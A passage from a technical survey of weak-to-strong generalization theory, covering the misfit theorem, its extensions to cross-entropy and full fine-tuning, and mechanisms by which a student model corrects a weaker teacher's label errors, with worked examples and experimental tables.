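Theory also supports the idea that differences between the models help. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, analyse linear models whose data contains a majority and a minority group, such as cows photographed on grass and cows photographed on sand. The student gains more when it and the teacher represent the groups differently. If the minority has the same share in the teacher's training data and the student's, the student always beats the teacher given enough weak labels. If the shares differ, it may not,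 even with unlimited weak labels, and its gain tends to shrink as the difference in shares grows. In data like this, the overall $q$ could be low even if the student copies many of the teacher's errors in the minority group, so $p$ and $q$ are worth calculating for each group.

### Are shared errors worse than random ones?

The evidence so far suggests that random errors do the least harm and shared errors the most. *SIMIT* (2026), a paper on vision-language models that improve themselves, measures the label error rate on questions the base model gets wrong and subtracts the rate on questions it gets right. In the example above, 150 shared errors give 150/250 − 150/750, or 0.4, and 75 give 0. *SIMIT* argues that a high value is harmful because further training on such labels reinforces the model's existing mistakes.

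An arithmetic experiment in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) supports this. A model learned from numbers of up to 10 digits, then trained for eight rounds on its own answers for numbers of 11 to 18 digits. For 19-digit numbers, its own answers were worse training data than answers of similar accuracy whose errors were random numbers. The model tolerated having up to 80% of the answers replaced with random numbers.

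*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) found the opposite. Its labels also came from the pretrained model, and always produced substantially better results than randomly flipped labels of the same accuracy. The paper suggests that the model's own labels fit its understanding of the task better.

These results may be compatible. If the labels are wrong mainly on questions the model would have missed anyway, they do little additional harm, and the labels on the other questions are correct. Randomly flipped labels contradict answers the model would otherwise get right. Fine-tuning on many examples can average out those contradictions, but *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* placed the labelled examples in a prompt, which holds far fewer. In the arithmetic experiment, by contrast, errors could accumulate over the rounds. This explanation is untested. A fair test would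 compare both kinds of error in the same model, with prompting and with fine-tuning.

Under any of these accounts, labels that share the student's errors can't correct them. This may become a bigger limitation as models improve. Across 130 language models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also found the strongest correlations between accurate models. Using several teachers doesn't necessarily help. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the Colombian law questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

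## Predicting true error from disagreement with the teacher

Misfit can be measured without true labels, unlike error copying, which requires one for every test question. For squared error and a certain kind of student, misfit also puts a lower limit on the gain, so if we know the teacher's true error, we can calculate an upper limit on the student's.

### The misfit theorem

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove this for a student that keeps its pretrained features fixed and trains only a final layer on top of them. Let $V$ be the set of all prediction functions that such a student could end up with. As before, $g$ is the teacher, $s$ the student and $f^*$ the truth, and $\|g-f^*\|^2$ is the average squared difference between two functions. The theorem has three conditions:

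1. $V$ is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in $V$ is also in $V$.
2. $V$ contains the truth.
3. The student is the function in $V$ with the lowest expected squared error against the teacher's labels.

Then

$$\|s-f^*\|^2 \;\le\; \|g-f^*\|^2 - \|s-g\|^2.$$

The student's true error is at most the teacher's true error minus the misfit, so the gain is at least as large as the misfit. For accuracy on yes-or-no questions, by contrast, disagreement set an upper limit on the gain. The theorem assumes nothing about the teacher, so it holds however systematic the teacher's errors are. Linear final layers meet the first condition because a weighted average of two linear functions is linear. The third condition requires unlimited weak labels and training to the minimum.

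The earlier argument that a student copies its teacher perfectly also assumed unlimited labels and complete training. The two results are compatible. If $V$ contains the teacher's function, the student ends up identical to the teacher, so the misfit is zero and the theorem's lower bound on the gain is also zero. The student can improve on the teacher only when its final layer cannot reproduce the teacher's function.

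### Proof by projection

Think of each function as a point, and of $\|g-s\|$ as the distance between two points. The student is the point of $V$ closest to the teacher, which mathematicians call the projection of the teacher onto $V$. Write $\langle a, b\rangle$ for the average of $a(x)b(x)$ over all examples. Expanding the square gives

$$\|g-f^*\|^2 = \|g-s\|^2 + \|s-f^*\|^2 + 2\langle g-s,\; s-f^*\rangle,$$

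so the theorem holds if the last term isn't negative.

To show this, start at the student and move a small fraction $t$ of the way towards the truth, to the point $h_t = s + t(f^*-s)$. This point is a weighted average of two members of $V$, so it is in $V$ too. No point in $V$ is closer to the teacher than the student is, and therefore

$$0 \;\le\; \|h_t-g\|^2 - \|s-g\|^2 \;=\; 2t\,\langle g-s,\; s-f^*\rangle + t^2\|s-f^*\|^2.$$

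Divide by $t$ and let $t$ shrink to zero. The second term disappears, which leaves $\langle g-s,\, s-f^*\rangle \ge 0$, as required.

In the triangle formed by teacher, student and truth, the angle at the student is at least 90 degrees. The squared distance from teacher to truth is therefore at least the sum of the squares of the other two sides. If $V$ is flat, as it is when the final layer can be any linear function, the student could also move directly away from the truth without leaving $V$. The same argument then rules out an angle greater than 90 degrees, so the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the gain equals the misfit.

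For example, let $u$ and $v$ be independent features, each equal to $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The true label is $u$, and the student can only use $u$. The teacher predicts $u + \sqrt{2}\,u + \sqrt{3}\,v$, so its error is $\sqrt{2}\,u + \sqrt{3}\,v$, with a mean square of $2 + 3 = 5$. The student's best fit to the teacher's labels is $(1+\sqrt{2})\,u$. This differs from the teacher's labels by $\sqrt{3}\,v$, for a misfit of 3, and from the true label by $\sqrt{2}\,u$, for a true error of 2. The true error equals the teacher's error of 5 minus the misfit of 3.

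If the teacher's error in $u$ had been $10u$ instead, the misfit would still be 3, but the student's true error would be 100. Misfit measures only how much the student improves on the teacher, so the student's error can still be large if the teacher's was.

### A student that can't represent the truth

No real student meets the second and third conditions exactly. Charikar and colleagues therefore prove a second version for a student trained on $n$ weak labels. Let $\varepsilon$ be the ceiling's true error, the lowest that any function in $V$ can reach. If all predictions stay within fixed limits, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

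$$\|s-f^*\|^2 \le \|g-f^*\|^2 - \|s-g\|^2 + O(\sqrt{\varepsilon}) + O\!\left(\Big(\tfrac{C}{n}\Big)^{1/4}\right) + O\!\left(\Big(\tfrac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}\Big)^{1/4}\right),$$

where $C$ measures how complex the set $V$ is and each $O(\cdot)$ hides a constant factor. The last two terms come from finite data. They shrink slowly, since halving them takes 16 times as many weak labels.

The $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ term can be large even for a good student. With unlimited labels, the proof gives it as $2\varepsilon + 2\sqrt{\varepsilon T} + 2\sqrt{\varepsilon D}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the ceiling's error, $T$ is the teacher's error and $D$ is the squared distance between student and ceiling. If $T$ is 5, the misfit is 3, $D$ is 2 and $\varepsilon$ is only 0.05, these terms add up to about 1.7 and raise the upper limit on the student's error from 2 to 3.7.

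For a flat $V$, Li and Cai replace the upper limit with an exact formula. They split the teacher's error into a part $e_\parallel$ that the student can represent and a part $e_\perp$ that it can't. Let $A$ be the student's own error floor, meaning its true error when it trains on perfect labels. Then

$$\|s-f^*\|^2 = A + \|e_\parallel\|^2, \qquad \text{gain} = \|e_\perp\|^2 - A.$$

The student filters out $e_\perp$ but adds its own error floor, so it beats the teacher only if the error it removes is larger than the floor. In the earlier example of equally accurate teachers, both teachers have an average error of 5 and the student's floor is 2. The student's error is 3 when it removes 4 of the teacher's error, and 6 when it removes only 1.

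| | Student can't represent the larger error | Student can represent the larger error |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered error | 4 | 1 |
| Error the student keeps | 1 | 4 |
| Student's floor | 2 | 2 |
| Student's true error | 3 | 6 |
| Gain | 2 | −1 |

When the floor isn't zero, misfit and filtered error are different quantities. The student fails to reproduce everything in the teacher's labels that is outside $V$, and some of that may be correct. Rearranging Li and Cai's identities gives

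$$\|s-f^*\|^2 = \big(\|g-f^*\|^2 - \|s-g\|^2\big) + 2A + 2\langle f^*_\perp,\; e_\perp\rangle,$$

with $f^*_\perp$ the part of the truth that the student can't represent. Take the sizes in the table and suppose that the last term is zero. The misfits are then 6 and 3, so the theorem's prediction, teacher error minus misfit, is $-1$ in one case and 2 in the other. The true errors are 3 and 6. Both predictions are 4 too low, which is twice the floor, yet they rank the two students correctly. The floor depends only on the student, so it shifts the prediction by the same amount for every teacher. The last term does depend on the teacher, and it can upset the ranking.

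A penalty on large parameters causes a different problem, because the student is no longer the closest function to the teacher. Li and Cai give the example of a learner that halves every label. If the truth is 1 and the teacher is perfect, the student predicts 0.5. Its misfit is 0.25 and its gain is $-0.25$, even though $V$ contains the truth.

### Tests on synthetic data

Charikar and colleagues first tested the theorem on synthetic data. A five-layer network with random parameters turned each example into 16 features, and every task was a random linear function of those features. They pretrained a two-layer network for the teacher and an eight-layer network for the student on 10 tasks with 2,000 examples each. For each of 100 new tasks, they then fitted the teacher's final layer to 2,000 true labels and the student's to 2,000 of the teacher's labels, and estimated the gain and the misfit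 on fresh examples.

The gain was almost equal to the misfit. The same was true when the student had the true features, which satisfies the second condition exactly, and when both models were made by adding noise to the true network, with less noise for the student. The relation held even in tests with three nonlinear functions applied after the final layer, which make $V$ non-convex. Language models that scored school essays and French customer reviews showed largely the same trend, again with only the final layer trained on the weak labels.

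When the eight-layer network instead taught the two-layer one, the plot of gain against misfit became a mirror image, and the student's loss of accuracy was about equal to its misfit. The exact formula predicts this. A nearly perfect teacher has almost no error to filter, so the gain is close to $-A$ and the misfit is close to $A$, where $A$ is the part of the truth that the student can't represent.

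The reversal also occurred without a swap. When Charikar and colleagues cut the pretraining to 5 tasks with 250 examples each, the simpler two-layer network learned better features than the eight-layer one, and misfit again measured an increase in error. In these experiments, misfit gave the size of the change in error, but the direction depended on which model had the better features for the task. Someone who sees only the two models' predictions can't tell which case applies, so a large misfit doesn't by itself show an improvement.

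### Choosing among teachers

Someone with several teachers could train a separate student on each one's labels and keep the student with the smallest teacher error minus misfit. Charikar and colleagues tried this rule on three datasets of molecular properties. The strong model was MolBERT, a 12-layer network pretrained on molecules for 100 passes through the data. The eight teachers were two-layer networks of different widths, pretrained for only two passes. These results are averaged over three splits of the Lipop dataset, where the models predict how readily a molecule dissolves in fat.

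| Teacher's width | Teacher error minus misfit | Student's true error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.897 | 1.071 | 0.174 |
| 48 | 0.973 | 1.129 | 0.156 |
| 24 | 1.033 | 1.120 | 0.087 |
| 64 | 1.062 | 1.144 | 0.082 |
| 32 | 1.062 | 1.130 | 0.068 |
| 16 | 1.146 | 1.195 | 0.049 |
| 12 | 1.150 | 1.187 | 0.037 |
| 8 | 1.196 | 1.240 | 0.044 |

The rule picked the best student, but the true error was higher than the predicted maximum in every row, so the rule was useful here only for ranking students.

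The difference also varies widely and is largest for the best students. One possible reason is that narrow teachers miss nearly the same part of the truth as the student. Their errors on that part make the last term of the exact formula negative, which cancels some of the $2A$. Finite data probably also contributes.

The rule did worse on the other two datasets. On ESOL it again picked the best student, but it predicted an error of at most $-0.89$ for a student whose true error was 1.39. A squared error can't be negative, so a negative bound shows that the theorem's conditions don't hold. On FreeSolv the rule picked a student with an error of 5.00, when the best student had 3.84.

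A natural baseline is to choose the widest teacher. On Lipop and ESOL this selects the same student as the rule, and on FreeSolv it selects one with an error of 4.78, slightly lower than that of the rule's choice. Charikar and colleagues' tables also allow a comparison of the full rankings. The rule's ranking has a rank correlation with the students' true errors of 0.93 on Lipop, 0.64 on ESOL and 0.57 on FreeSolv. For ranking by teacher width, the correlations are 0.76, 0.93 and 0.93. With eight students per dataset and large variation between splits, these results are inconclusive, but they give little reason to prefer the rule to choosing the widest teacher.

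The rule also has limited practical use because it needs each teacher's true error, and anyone with a labelled test set to measure that could score the students on it directly. The rule saves labels only if the teachers' errors are already known, for instance from a published evaluation on the same kind of data.

Choosing the teacher with the largest misfit and ignoring its error is worse. Suppose one teacher has an error of 5 and a misfit of 3, and another has an error of 20 and a misfit of 10. Under the theorem's conditions with a flat $V$, the second teacher's student gains more but has an error of 10, compared with 2 for the first teacher's student. Li and Cai prove that choosing teachers for the largest gain can be arbitrarily worse than choosing them for the lowest student error.

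A teacher's accuracy doesn't reliably predict its value to the student either. In one of Li and Cai's simulations, the rank correlation between the two was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly over all directions, and 0.34 when they had more structure. They leave open how often real teachers resemble the second case. They also prove that unlabelled data alone isn't enough to determine which teacher is best for a student.

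### Cross-entropy and the two directions of KL divergence

Most weak-to-strong experiments are classification tasks that use cross-entropy, to which the theorem doesn't directly apply. The Kullback–Leibler divergence behind cross-entropy isn't a distance, since its value changes when the two predictions trade places. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the proof by using a family of measures that includes both losses. A Bregman divergence starts from a strictly convex function $\psi$ and measures how far $\psi$ lies above its own tangent:

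$$D_\psi(a,b) = \psi(a) - \psi(b) - \psi'(b)(a-b).$$

With $\psi(a) = a^2$ this is the squared difference $(a-b)^2$. With $\psi(a) = a\ln a + (1-a)\ln(1-a)$ it is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no predictions. Every Bregman divergence obeys its own version of the inequality for obtuse triangles, and for cross-entropy the result is

$$L_{\text{true}}(s) \;\le\; L_{\text{true}}(g) - \mathbb{E}\,[\,\mathrm{KL}(s\,\|\,g)\,], \qquad \mathrm{KL}(s\,\|\,g) = s\ln\frac{s}{g} + (1-s)\ln\frac{1-s}{1-g}.$$

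The set of possible students must again be convex and contain the truth, which here is the true probability of "yes" for each example. The student must minimise the reverse KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(s\,\|\,g)$, which puts its own prediction first. Ordinary cross-entropy training minimises the forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,s)$, which puts the teacher's prediction first.

The direction of the KL divergence affects which student is best. Suppose a student must assign the same probability of "yes" to two questions. The true probability is 80% for both, but the teacher assigns 60% to one and 90% to the other. The best student averages the teacher's probabilities under forward KL and their log-odds under reverse KL.

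| Training loss | Student's probability | Misfit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 78.6% | 0.0674 | 0.0674 |
| Forward KL | 75.0% | 0.0633 | 0.0610 |

With forward KL, the gain is smaller than the misfit, so the inequality fails even though the set is convex and contains the truth. Reverse KL has the advantage that its misfit is a lower limit on the gain, but the reverse student isn't more accurate in general. If the true probability had been 75%, the forward student would have been exactly right.

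The usual classifier also breaks the convexity condition. It applies a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns a score into a probability, to a linear function of the features. The average of two steep S-curves with different midpoints has a plateau in the middle, which no single S-curve has. Mulgund and Pabbaraju avoid this problem by training a weighted mixture of $k$ classifiers on the same features. The inequality then holds with an extra error term of order $1/\sqrt{k}$, or $\sqrt{c/k}$ with $c$ classes, as long as the classifiers' probabilities aren't too close to 0 or 1.

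Mulgund and Pabbaraju tested mixtures of 100 classifiers, with GPT-2 teaching its three larger versions on four language datasets and AlexNet teaching two image models. On the language datasets, every student had a lower test loss than its teacher, and larger students had both a larger misfit and a lower loss. The image models showed the same trend. But the misfit was consistently larger than the gain, whereas under the theorem the gain should be at least as large as the misfit. They attribute much of this discrepancy to the students being unable to represent the true function, since even students trained on true labels had a substantial test loss.

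Scoring teacher and student against the best strong model's predictions instead of the true labels made the gain match the misfit much better. This supports the paper's explanation, but the gain then measures how much closer the student is than the teacher to that model's predictions, including its mistakes. The theorem also doesn't guarantee better accuracy, because a student can lower its cross-entropy just by becoming less confident in its wrong answers, without changing any of them.

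Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, independently prove the same inequality for reverse KL and add error terms for finite data and an imperfect student. They compared forward and reverse losses on two reward-modelling datasets, using GPT-2 and Pythia models with at most about 1.5 billion parameters. Reverse KL produced a better student than forward KL in all 12 settings of their main comparison. With the reverse losses, the student was at least as accurate as its teacher in 10 of the 12. The theorem limits the student's loss, not its accuracy, so the other two settings don't contradict it. Yao, Yang and colleagues warn that reverse KL concentrates on the teacher's confident answers and may therefore amplify very noisy labels.

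### Full fine-tuning

The theorems that guarantee a gain have so far assumed a student with fixed features. Full fine-tuning changes the features too, and the average of two fine-tuned networks' predictions usually isn't the prediction of any single network of that design, so the set of functions the student can represent isn't convex. Training also tends to stop well short of the minimum, and the student may then differ from its teacher just because it hasn't learned much. In an extreme case, the true label and the teacher's label are both 1 for every example and an untrained student predicts 0, so its misfit is 1 and its gain is $-1$.

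Some weaker results don't require convexity, including the square-root bound from Yao and colleagues described earlier. *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) extends that bound to the f-divergences, which average a convex function of the ratio between two probabilities. This family includes both directions of KL and the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. For every f-divergence, the two models' errors differ by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement.

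Neither bound guarantees a gain, and both are loose for small disagreements. If the misfit is 0.01, its square root is 0.1, so ignoring the constant, the bound allows a change ten times as large as the gain the misfit theorem would predict.

Yao and colleagues prove a similar bound for calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. For yes-or-no tasks, the calibration errors of student and teacher differ by at most $\sqrt{1-e^{-M}}$, where $M$ is the forward KL misfit. At a misfit of 0.01 the bound is still 10 percentage points, so a well-calibrated teacher and a small misfit don't ensure a well-calibrated student.

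Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, recover a gain without assuming that the set is convex or contains the truth. They average over the randomness of training as well as over test examples, as if someone repeated the whole experiment many times with new teachers and students. For squared error they obtain

$$\mathbb{E}\|s-f^*\|^2 \le \mathbb{E}\|g-f^*\|^2 - \mathbb{E}\|s-g\|^2 + 2\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|s-f^*\|^2}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|s-\bar g_s\|^2},$$

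where $\bar g_s$ is the average of all the teachers that could have led to this particular student, weighted by how probable each one is. Xu and colleagues call it the posterior mean teacher. If the student matches it, the last term is zero and the gain equals the misfit.

Suppose teachers trained on different samples all share an error with a mean square of 2, and each also has its own error, with a mean square of 3, which averages out across teachers. A student that matches the average teacher has a misfit of 3 and a true error of 2. These are the same numbers as in the earlier worked case, but here the student removes errors that vary between teachers rather than errors it can't represent.

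This inequality is hard to apply to one actual teacher. If the teacher is fixed, it is the only one that could have led to the student, so $\bar g_s$ is $g$ and the last square root is the square root of the misfit. The inequality then holds for any student. For a teacher error of 5 and a misfit of 3, it allows a student error of up to 15.7. The last term also contains the student's true error, the quantity to be predicted.

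Xu and colleagues show that the last term vanishes in one example, ridge regression with a very wide student and fewer weak labels than input dimensions. With half as many labels as dimensions, the misfit approaches half of the teacher's variance. Their assumptions keep the average teacher's parameters bounded as the number of dimensions grows, so in the limit the teacher's predictions are almost entirely random variation. The student gains because it has too few labels to learn all of that variation. For cross-entropy, they derive an inequality of the same form but can't yet show when its extra term becomes small.

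They also fully fine-tuned GPT-2 and Qwen models with up to 14 billion parameters. Students trained on the combined predictions of several teachers had lower test loss than students of a single teacher, as the theory suggests. On Amazon reviews, however, most of the students' loss was bias, the part of the error that stays the same across training runs, and combining teachers can't remove mistakes that all of them make.

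## When a student corrects its teacher

The misfit theorem explains the gain of a student that can't represent its teacher's errors. A fully fine-tuned language model can represent most of those errors but may still correct its teacher. Researchers have proposed several explanations. Copying an error might contradict correct labels on similar examples, the student might have too few labels or too little training time to learn the errors, or pretraining might have made the truth much easier to learn.

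### Correct labels on similar examples

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, use a crude teacher for film reviews. It labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and gives no label otherwise. It labels only 6% of reviews. Among those, it is right on 89.5% of the negative reviews and 67.1% of the positive ones.

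Suppose a negative review calls the film "an incredible burden". The rule labels it positive, but correctly labels a paraphrase that says "a horrible burden" as negative. If the student always gives a review and its paraphrases the same answer, copying the error on the original makes it get the paraphrase wrong too, which raises its training loss.

To see how much correction this implies, consider only reviews with the same true label. Let $\alpha$ be the share that the rule gets wrong, and let $p$ and $q$ be the student's rates of agreement where the rule is right and wrong, as before. The key assumption is called expansion: if some reviews make up a share $u$ of the correctly labelled ones, their paraphrases make up at least a share $cu$ of the wrongly labelled ones. The student is right on a share $p$ of the correctly labelled reviews and gives their paraphrases the same answer, so it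 must correct at least a share $cp$ of the errors:

$$1-q \ge cp.$$

The earlier identity for accuracy and agreement then gives

$$\text{true error} - \text{weak-label error} = \alpha(2q-1) \le \alpha(1-2cp).$$

The theorem requires the student to fit the weak labels closely enough that $p$ is at least 3/4, so the right-hand side is at most $\alpha(1-\tfrac{3}{2}c)$. If the student's answers vary between paraphrases of some reviews, the bound has an extra term that grows with the share of such reviews.

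With $\alpha = 0.3$, $p = 0.95$ and $c = 0.8$, the student corrects at least 76% of the errors and is at least 89.3% accurate. If the rule mislabels a review and all its paraphrases, none of them has a correct label to counter the error, so this argument gives no reason to expect the student to correct it.

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan trained two students, both linear classifiers, on the rule's labels. The first used word counts, so it can reproduce the rule with just two words. The second used features from SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that gives similar features to sentences with similar meanings.

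| Reviews | Share of test set | Rule | Word-count student | SentenceBERT student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled by the rule, negative | 4% | 89.5% | 89.5% | 95.5% |
| Labelled by the rule, positive | 2% | 67.1% | 67.1% | 69.1% |
| Not labelled, negative | 46% | – | 100% | 85.8% |
| Not labelled, positive | 48% | – | 0% | 74.9% |
| All | 100% | – | 50.1% | 81.8% |

The word-count student copied the rule exactly and labeled all the other reviews negative. The SentenceBERT student corrected more than half of the errors on negative reviews, but its 2-point improvement on positive reviews was smaller than the variation between training runs.

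The theory predicted this difference. The measured $c$ was 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones. With these values, a slightly tighter version of the bound limits the student's error to 5% on negative reviews and 37% on positive ones, compared with the rule's errors of 11% and 33%. The student's highest errors in five runs were 4% and 35%.

The experiment used one dataset and one rule, and its measurement of $c$ is only approximate. Searching every possible set of reviews for the one with the fewest paraphrases among the errors is infeasible, so Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan retrained the student five times and used the lowest value they found. They also used a model trained on true labels to check that the paraphrases kept their sentiment.

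A simpler check for this mechanism is to paraphrase a sample of training examples without changing their correct answers. If the teacher's label often changes between paraphrases and the student's answer rarely does, the student has the contradictory labels it needs to correct the teacher. If the teacher gives every paraphrase the same wrong label, there is little reason to expect such correction.

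### Examples the teacher did not label

Correcting a teacher's wrong labels is different from labelling examples the teacher left unlabelled. The rule assigns no label to 94% of the reviews, so the student's overall accuracy of 81.8% mostly measures how well it handles those reviews. The same classifier reached 89.4% when trained on true labels. A PGR for the whole test set would depend on how the teacher's missing labels were scored, so it's better to report results separately for the reviews the rule labels and those it doesn't.

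For extension, the theorem requires the unlabelled reviews to have paraphrases among both the correctly and the wrongly labelled ones. If the student is consistent across paraphrases and even small sets of reviews expand, then

$$\text{true error on unlabelled examples} \le \frac{\text{weak-label error} - c\alpha}{c(1-2\alpha)}.$$

With $c = 1$, the right-hand side is the formula that recovers the true error under random flips. Each set of unlabelled reviews then has correct and wrong labels nearby in roughly the overall proportions, so the teacher's systematic errors act like random noise on these reviews. In the experiment, the bound for unlabelled negative reviews was 37% and the highest error was 16%. For unlabelled positive reviews, the bound was 33% and the highest error was 29%.

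### Fitting every weak label

A student can also improve on its teacher while fitting every label it trained on. In *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, Wu and Sahai (2025) analyse linear classifiers that fit all their training labels exactly. With enough weak labels, the student's accuracy approaches 100% even as the teacher's approaches 50%, although the student could represent its teacher perfectly.

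Both models have far more features than training examples, and each uses the smallest parameters that fit every label. The true answer depends on one feature. Pretraining makes this feature and a few others vary much more than the rest, and this difference is larger in the student than in the teacher.

The teacher is trained on few true labels and learns the relevant feature only weakly, so its labels are right slightly more often than chance. When the student fits these labels, the small majority of correct ones consistently pushes the parameter for the relevant feature in the right direction, and the effect adds up across examples. The student also fits the wrong labels, by making small adjustments to a huge number of minor features. These features barely overlap between examples, so the adjustments have little effect on new predictions. Researchers call this benign overfitting.

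The student's accuracy is

$$\frac12 + \frac1\pi \arctan\!\left(\frac{\text{contribution of the true feature}}{\text{contribution of everything else}}\right).$$

If the ratio is 0.1, accuracy is 53%. It rises to 75% at a ratio of 1 and 97% at 10.

The theorem describes how many weak labels the student needs as the teacher's number of true labels, $n$, grows. Suppose the student has $n^2$ features, and $n^{0.5}$ favoured ones account for a share $n^{-0.9}$ of the total variance. The teacher has $n^{1.8}$ features, and its $n^{0.5}$ favoured ones account for a share $n^{-1}$. Under Wu and Sahai's formula, the student's accuracy then stays near chance with fewer than about $n^{1.3}$ weak labels and approaches 100% with more. With true labels, about $n^{0.8}$ would be enough.

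The theorem also applies only up to about $n^{1.4}$ weak labels in this case. Wu and Sahai expect a student trained by gradient descent to imitate its teacher once the weak labels far outnumber the features. In their simulations, where the teacher had 50 true labels, the student's accuracy rose gradually with more weak labels.

A student of this kind agrees with its teacher on all of the training examples but on a noticeably smaller share of new ones. Its true accuracy keeps rising as researchers add weak labels, even though it already fits the training labels perfectly.

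### Penalties and early stopping

The student may also outperform its teacher just because it avoids a mistake in the teacher's training. Suppose the correct parameters have a mean square of 1, and a teacher trained without a penalty learns those parameters plus noise with a mean square of 0.25, so its error is 0.25. Given plenty of weak labels, a ridge student multiplies all of the teacher's parameters by the same factor below 1. If the factor is 0.8, shrinking the correct parameters adds $0.2^2 = 0.04$ to the student's error, but the noise now contributes only $0.8^2 \times 0.25 = 0.16$, for a total error of 0.20.

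A teacher with the best penalty would have reached 0.20 by itself, and shrinking its parameters further would only increase the error. Moniri and Hassani prove more generally that, in ordinary ridge regression, the student can never do better than the teacher if the teacher's penalty is at or above its optimum. If the teacher's penalty is below the optimum, a student with more weak labels than features improves on the teacher with any sufficiently small penalty of its own, while a student with fewer labels than features improves only within a limited range of penalties, and in some settings not at all.

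Researchers can test this explanation by retraining the teacher with a stronger penalty or by stopping its training earlier. If the teacher then catches up with the student, the student's advantage came from the teacher's poor training.

A strong student can beat even an optimally penalised teacher if its own penalty suits the task better. Moniri and Hassani model pretraining as a direction in which the student's parameters can be large with little penalty. When this direction is close enough to the true one, the student keeps more of the true signal for the same reduction in noise. In their simulations, the student beat an optimally penalised teacher when the direction was strongly aligned with the true one, but not when it was weakly aligned.

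Stopping training early has a similar effect to a penalty. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, study two-layer networks with a random first layer, where only the second layer is trained. The student has no pretraining and differs from its teacher only in having many more neurons. With unlimited weak labels, it can still do much better than its teacher, but only if training stops early.

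For this kind of network, Oliveira and Paquette split the student's error into the part of the truth it hasn't learned and the noise it has picked up from the teacher's particular set of random neurons. With more training, the unlearned part shrinks and the noise grows, so the error is lowest at an intermediate point, which is the best stopping time mentioned earlier.

In an experiment, the student's true accuracy would rise and then fall back towards the teacher's, while its agreement with the teacher on new examples kept rising. The benefit may also grow with scale. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Features Ridge Regression* shows that the student can change the test error's scaling law, the rate at which error falls as resources grow, and not just the level of error.

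### How the amount of data changes the outcome

Having few weak labels can be enough to keep a student from copying its teacher. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) use linear models with the same features for teacher and student, and train both the same way, to convergence and without a regularization penalty. The student can still outperform its teacher because $m$ weak labels determine its parameters in only $m$ directions, and training leaves the rest at zero.

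Real inputs tend to vary a lot in a few directions and only slightly in many others. The student learns mainly the directions with the most variation, which helps if the truth lies there and much of the teacher's noise lies elsewhere. If every direction mattered equally, discarding some would remove truth and noise in the same proportions. The student needs enough labels to learn the truth, but with too many it also learns the noise. Depending on the noise and on how quickly the variation declines from one direction to the next, the student may improve on its teacher at every label count below the number of features, or only within one range of label counts or two separate ones.

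When the student is a wider network than its teacher, either the number of weak labels or the student's width can limit its performance. If labels are the limit, adding more eventually eliminates the student's gain over its teacher, but if width is the limit, more labels only reduce random error. The same increase in data could therefore have opposite effects on two students, which matters when extrapolating from a small experiment.

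*From Linear to Nonlinear* studies how training time interacts with the amount of data in a nonlinear student. Each example contains one patch of noise and two informative patches, each of which is either easy or hard to learn. The teacher, a linear network, can't use the hard patches because they appear with either sign and their effects cancel. It therefore labels nearly all examples with an easy patch correctly but does no better than chance on those with two hard patches. The student learns the hard patches from examples with one easy and one hard patch, where the teacher's labels are nearly always right, and can then correct the teacher on examples with two hard patches.

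In the simulations the teacher was 85.1% accurate, and the result depended on the number of weak labels:

- With 75 labels, the student fitted every label, mostly by memorising noise, and scored close to its teacher on new examples.
- With 2,000, it again fitted every label but learned enough about the hard patches to beat its teacher.
- With 20,000, it reached near-perfect test accuracy while its accuracy on the weak training labels was still about the teacher's. Further training raised its score on the weak labels and lowered its true accuracy.

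The decline in the third case is plausible because, under cross-entropy, an example pulls on the parameters in proportion to one minus the probability that the student gives its label. Once the student is 99% confident in the right answers, a correctly labelled example has a pull of 0.01 and a wrongly labelled one 0.99. A single error then balances 99 correct labels, and the student starts to unlearn the hard patches. *From Linear to Nonlinear* proves the early success but supports the later decline only with experiments and this kind of informal argument.

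The paper also includes an experiment with pairs of handwritten digits, some dimmed to make them hard to see. The task was to tell whether the digits were even or odd. Every student made 300 training updates, each using the whole dataset.

| Weak labels | Teacher | Student | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.1% | 84.6% | −1.4 points |
| 1,000 | 85.9% | 88.3% | 2.4 points |
| 1,500 | 86.4% | 88.5% | 2.0 points |
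| 2,000 | 86.7% | 87.4% | 0.8 points |
| 2,500 | 85.9% | 86.6% | 0.7 points |

The gain rises and then falls, as the theory predicts. However, the students' accuracy had standard deviations of 1 to 4 points over five runs, so the decline after 1,000 labels is only suggestive.

### What pretraining contributes

Medvedev and colleagues' students had no pretraining, but Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that pretraining is essential for language models. They study a task whose answer depends on a single direction $v^*$ in $d$-dimensional space, through a function with no simple linear or quadratic trend. A student's random starting parameters $w$ have a correlation of only about $1/\sqrt d$ with $v^*$, or 0.001 in a million dimensions, so the signal in the training data is too faint to follow. If the number of examples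 grows only in proportion to $d$, the student makes no progress even with true labels.

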